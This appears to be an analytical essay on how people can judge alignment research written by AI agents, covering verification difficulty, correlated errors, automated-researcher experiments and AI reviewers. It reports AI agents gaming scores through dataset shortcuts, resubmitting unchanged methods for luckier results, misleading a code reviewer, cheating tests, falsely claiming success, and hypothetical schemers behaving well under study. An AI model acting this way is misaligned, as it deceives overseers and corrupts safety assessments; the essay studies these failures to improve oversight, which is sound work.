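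A third possibility is unpublished work by established researchers, judged by a panel that has time to read it closely. The panel should include people who disagree about alignment, and each member should say whether a proposal's subproblem matters, whether its result is correct, and whether the result solves the subproblem. Requiring everyone to approve would leave only the safest proposals, which quick readers are least likely to miss. So the organisers could plant proposals that only some of the panel admired, and report the results separately. One reader might pass eight out of ten proposals that appeal to people who expect a sharp left turn, and three out of ten that appeal to people who don't. The organisers would then know to send the second kind to somebody else, though they still wouldn't know which side was right about the proposals.

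## Judging alignment research written by AI systems

Someone who wrongly rejects a stranger's proposal may lose an idea that nobody will submit again. Wrongly rejecting an AI system's proposal matters less, because the system can write another within the hour. The bigger concern is accepting work that is wrong, which AI authorship makes more likely in two ways.

One difficulty is the amount of work to check. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) describe AI agents that wrote 1,601 short papers, each proposing a method for making a model behave better. Reading them all closely, at three hours each, would take one person about 4,800 hours, or well over two years of full-time work.

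Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which rewards a system for work that only seems right when people can't tell the difference. For example, a reviewer might approve 90 percent of sound proposals and 5 percent of flawed ones. If she reads 1,000 proposals and 100 of them are sound, she approves 90 sound ones and 45 flawed ones, so two thirds of what she approves is sound. If the developers then train the system on her verdicts, it could learn to write flawed proposals that she approves 40 percent of the time. In another 1,000 proposals with the same mix, she would approve 90 sound ones and 360 flawed ones, so only a fifth of what she approves would be sound, even though she is just as careful as before.

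### Is checking a solution easier than finding one?

Leike wants a model to do most alignment research while people check it, which saves effort only if checking the research is easier than doing it. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), written when he was at OpenAI, he argued that checking is easier. Comparing two smartphones, for example, is much easier than building a better one, and he thinks research is similar. Writing a NeurIPS paper typically takes more than 1,000 hours and four reviews take about 12 hours in total, yet two committees agree on 77 percent of decisions to accept or reject.

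That figure makes the reviewers look better than they were, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on about 62 percent of them. The reviewers still did better than chance, with about an eightieth of the effort the authors spent.

Leike himself gives some exceptions, where checking something is harder than producing it. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a squiggle is yours. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very hard to tell whether a given file is an encrypted picture of a dog.

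John Wentworth thinks the principle that checking work is easier than producing it mostly describes problems that people picked because their solutions are easy to check. As a counterexample, he notes that anyone can write a one-line program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether any given program will stop. One reply is that a customer who wants a program that stops can reject any program that isn't obviously fine. Wentworth answered that this is much less reassuring if the programmer is looking for programs that seem obviously fine to the customer but aren't. He also thinks writing secure software is easier than verifying that software is secure.

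Leike's and Wentworth's examples are both sound, but they describe different tasks. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike says people will struggle to find all the subtle bugs in a large program written by an AI, but can much more easily check a possible bug that a second AI points out. Confirming that no bugs remain is harder. A program's author can stick to methods they understand, but a checker has to deal with whatever methods the author used. Safety claims usually require someone to confirm that nothing important is wrong, so Wentworth's example is closer to the difficult part of judging them.

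Leike accepts much of this. He warns that work designed to deceive may be far harder to check than honest work. For instance, someone who controls only the random numbers used in training can plant a hidden flaw in a model, and a reviewer who didn't know this was possible would miss it. He has also said unaided people probably won't be able to tell all good alignment proposals from bad ones, though he is more optimistic about people with AI assistants.

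A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a discussion of Leike's plan, objected that choosing proposals that look promising to a reviewer also rewards those that fool the reviewer. Critics sometimes make this point by counting, but we can conclude little from the count without knowing how an author arrives at a document. If 2²⁰⁰ possible documents would persuade a reviewer and only 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct, a system that picks a persuasive document at random will almost never pick a correct one. The same count would apply to human authors, but they sometimes write correct papers because they don't pick at random.

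This weakens another of Leike's arguments. He points out that if alignment research were no easier to check than to do, someone who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else to use the solution. But people trust a colleague's work partly because they believe the colleague was trying to get it right. They have less reason to believe that about a system trained to win their approval.

### What experiments and proofs can check

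Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. For example, a detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi partly because the suspect probably couldn't have invented it. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence. Most evaluation in practice combines the two approaches, and people need to know more about the author when they can tell less from the work itself.

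Carlsmith, a philosopher, then divides research by how people can check it:

- **Experiments** can test a claim such as "punishing a model for expressing bad intentions in its written reasoning hides its cheating without stopping it".
- **Formal methods** can test mathematical claims. People have historically been fairly good at telling whether a proof is correct, even without software to check it.
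- **Conceptual research** is work that neither experiments nor formal methods can test by the time somebody needs a verdict. People can only think and argue about it, as they do in philosophy, where disagreements tend to persist.

Carlsmith groups the first two as "normal science", which he thinks people judge reasonably well. Work that aims to improve a single number is even easier to judge. The division doesn't depend on how original the work is. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but it isn't conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense because people could check its mathematics and predictions. He does count logical induction as conceptual research, presumably because its proofs can't show that its criterion is the right one.

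Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first, then using huge amounts of it to find better ways of checking conceptual research. Several of his suggested experiments use problems with known answers. Researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use the AI to reproduce them. They could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test which kinds of AI assistance help those people catch more. They could also train an AI on data up to some past date and score its forecasts of what happened next.

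Researchers could train a model on physics problems at the easiest level and test it on the next level up, which people can still mark. The result would be some evidence of how well the model will do at a level people can't mark.

These experiments all measure success on questions with known answers, but the plan needs the lessons to carry over to questions whose answers nobody knows. Carlsmith admits that the experiments are harder to run in fields such as philosophy, though he thinks philosophers agree fairly well about narrower matters, such as whether an objection is forceful. The experiments could also mislead people if the AI were scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own), because it could behave well whenever someone was studying it.

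He is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy automated researcher without major conceptual advances. But he acknowledges that the case for trusting it would be partly conceptual, since someone would have to combine the results of many different experiments into one estimate of risk.

### How convincing research could add up to a wrong answer

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute think this last step could go badly wrong even if no AI is scheming. They imagine a series of AI agents, each more capable than the one before. Each agent helps people study its successor and produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the successor isn't scheming. If that probability is high enough, developers use the successor to help assess the next agent.

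The first danger is that individual papers may contain errors. Researchers have to judge what each proxy shows about a future agent, and people are often bad at this. An agent trained on their judgements will learn their mistakes, and the same people will tend to miss those mistakes when they review its work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of samples. Many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch, but Bowkis and colleagues expect that to change as people give agents work that is harder to verify.

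The other danger is combining the evidence wrongly even when each paper is correct on its own. Their example is ten papers that all suggest the next agent is safe but share an assumption about how AI agents work. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the next agent is scheming. Each study always gives a clean result for an agent that isn't scheming, and gives one for a schemer half the time. If the studies are independent, ten clean results reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.02 percent. But suppose there is also a 10 percent chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case all ten studies would give clean results for a schemer. The chance of scheming after ten clean results is then about 2.5 percent, roughly a hundred times higher. Another thousand clean results that rest on the same assumption would hardly lower it.

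Papers written by AI systems may not be independent evidence, just as experts on a panel may not be independent if they all learned from the same few authors, but the links between papers can be harder to see. Papers may be connected as a group even when no two of them are. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, the first result, the second result, and whether they match are three facts. Any two are independent of each other, but together they determine the third. The links can also change. If an agent learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once.

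Human research has both problems. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect worse from AI research:

- Training on approval leaves behind the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.
- Some AI mistakes don't look like human ones. An agent might name a file `scheming_test.py` and so tell the model under test what the test is for.
- Future solutions may depend on concepts or arguments that people can't follow.
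- Copies of one model have the same weights and training data, so they tend to be wrong together.
- A larger body of papers contains more hidden connections, and reviewers have less time for each paper.

In most sciences, later work exposes errors like these. For much of the 19th century, physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and they had time to discover their mistake. But a developer who relies on a mistaken safety assessment may release a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

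Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train agents to do this work well, and neither is ready. Developers could train them on similar tasks that people can mark and hope the skill carries over. Or they could break a hard judgement into easier ones, for instance by having two AIs debate it until the dispute comes down to a single point. But some of the pieces would still need judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next agent. Existing methods also can't combine the pieces well when their uncertainties are linked. One suggestion for giving people much less to read is to have an agent periodically replace a large body of research with a few new papers, and to score those papers by how well another agent can predict the original conclusions from them.

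The argument depends on how training works and on examples from today's models, but it doesn't include a measured comparison of undetected errors in AI and human research. Chen and colleagues reply that in their experiments, benchmarks chosen in advance determined whether a method worked, so an agent couldn't succeed merely by persuading a person. They accept that the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. Such benchmarks avoid flawed human verdicts on each method, but people still have to judge whether the benchmarks measure the right thing.

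### Agents that try to raise a score

The first large experiment of this kind used weak-to-strong generalisation, where a strong model learns from a weaker one's answers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the problem to nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents invented methods, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. The researchers scored the methods by the share of the performance gap recovered on test questions whose answers the agents couldn't see.

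Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 percent in five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because they could invent new methods while the researchers were tuning known ones. The agents could also submit answers as often as they liked and see their score each time, so the test that measured their results also guided their search.

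The best method still worked when the team applied it to mathematics and coding questions. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. The team then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. The method gained half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to get good enough signals from the larger model. The 97 percent score was accurate for two small models on one set of data, but it was a poor guide to results elsewhere.

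The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On the mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often right. On the coding questions, they worked out which AI model had probably written each solution and which models were usually correct. The team had tried to remove such shortcuts in advance, and ended up using only the chat data for the main experiment.

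Two agents can also interpret the same instruction differently. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes six runs in which Codex and Claude tried to reduce errors on Quran recitation data. Codex finished ahead by a factor of ten, partly because it ran more experiments. When Claude stopped, after 13 experiments, Codex was only modestly ahead, with error scores of 0.026 to 0.044 against 0.062 to 0.088. Claude had refused to write special rules for individual rows, though the instructions didn't forbid them. Someone comparing only the final scores would have preferred Codex, whose method was probably less useful on new recordings.

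### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

Chen and colleagues made their test harder to game. Their agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to train a small model. The agents saw scores on three to five benchmarks, but not the test questions.

For each benchmark, the team measured how much of the distance to a perfect score a method had closed:

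closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

The team combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* fractions together and takes the *n*th root. A method that closes 60 percent of the distance on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores zero, although its ordinary average would be 40 percent. An agent therefore can't score well by excelling on one benchmark and ignoring another. The team also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

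The leading method for each failure beat the untrained model on an extra benchmark that the agents never saw. The team used that benchmark to choose methods for further testing, then ran automated audits that had played no part in the choice. The audits found less of the bad behaviour in almost every case, and the methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised for a single benchmark instead, the improvement didn't generalise.

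For comparison, 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea, and the team implemented the ideas and scored them on the same benchmarks. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and did so after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues rightly don't treat this as a direct contest. The people submitted one idea and never saw a result, while the agents could revise their methods after every score. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both improved the score and preserved the model's abilities, so an agent could beat the people with a method that helped only a little. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores with random errors of about 3 points, the luckiest would appear nearly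 8 points better than it was. The experiment shows that an agent with feedback can beat an expert without it, and that the agent costs about $4 an hour while the expert costs $150.

Starting the agents from human ideas didn't help either. Thirty runs that began with a researcher's idea did about as well as thirty that didn't. But in the earlier experiment, giving each agent a different starting direction led to faster progress and a higher final score.

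The agents' papers also support part of the worry about correlated research. Of the methods for reducing flattery, 98 percent used the same basic approach, and of the methods for reducing power-seeking, 95 percent used one family of training methods. Anyone who counted the flattery papers as independent evidence for their shared approach would be badly overconfident in it.

In the last test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on automated audits for the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released version. Here Sonnet was optimizing for the audit score itself, so the 65 percent is weaker evidence of real improvement than the earlier audits were.

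All these studies judged the research by a numerical score. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported a test that relied on expert judgment instead. AI agents wrote two papers, and the researchers who had done the original work rejected both. Two papers is a very small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may prefer their own approach. But the result is a reason not to infer from high benchmark scores that agents can do research whose quality experts have to judge.

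### AI systems as reviewers

If people can't read everything the agents write, other AI systems will have to read some of it. Chen and colleagues already rely on AI reviewers. Before each training run, one copy of Claude Opus 4.8 checked the agent's code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the paper described the code accurately. Afterwards, the same model reviewed the agents' records, including their written reasoning, and confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In eight, an agent had tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan.

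The 2.4 percent figure includes only the cheating that the reviewer caught. The true rate could be higher, and a reviewer that is a copy of the author may have the same blind spots. The agents also weren't trying very hard to hide their cheating, since many stated their intentions in their reasoning.

Reviewing a whole study is a broader task than checking code against rules. The Unjournal pays experts to evaluate research in economics and policy, and its *Benchmarking AI Research Evaluation* reports early results from comparing their ratings with an AI model's. GPT-5.2 Pro rated 55 papers that at least two experts had already rated. Its ratings had a correlation of about 0.4 to 0.6 with theirs, depending on which quality was being rated.

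Whether that is good depends on how well experts agree with one another. If a single expert review has a reliability of 0.3, one expert's ratings would correlate at about 0.37 with the average of two others, and the AI would be doing at least as well as an expert. If the reliability is 0.5, that correlation rises to about 0.58, and the AI would mostly be doing worse than an expert.

The AI looks less capable when its written criticisms are compared with the experts'. On a review of child development studies, it raised only 40 percent of the experts' main criticisms. For example, the experts asked whether a questionnaire was valid in India, while the AI concentrated on statistical methods. On a paper about regrowing forests, the AI supposedly raised 88 percent of the experts' criticisms, but it ranked the paper at the 87th percentile, while the experts put it at the 50th.

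Even these percentages are doubtful, because another AI judged which criticisms matched. In one case, an expert had found an error in converting units, while the AI reviewer had criticized the wording of a question, a problem the paper's authors had already acknowledged. The AI judge rated this a 90 percent match. The Unjournal calls the results very preliminary and says that people need to check the matching. It also warns that expert reviews aren't a perfect standard of quality.

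The financial case for using AI reviewers is still strong. The Unjournal spends about $1,700 to have two experts evaluate a paper, while running the AI costs a few dollars. The Unjournal estimates that a mixed process, in which people still choose the papers and supervise, might cost around $400.

The evidence is better for using an AI to help a human reviewer than for using one to replace the reviewer. In work that Leike cites from his time at OpenAI, a model that criticised answers helped people find 50 percent more flaws than they found alone. But the task wasn't hard for people, so the result is weak evidence about research that they struggle to follow.

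Bowkis and colleagues propose a more relevant test. One team would tell an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI help. As with faults planted in a model, the organisers could count how many errors each review method caught. The count would cover only errors that somebody had thought of planting, and Bowkis and colleagues worry in large part about mistakes that no person would think of. The organisers would therefore do well to let the agent choose some of the errors.
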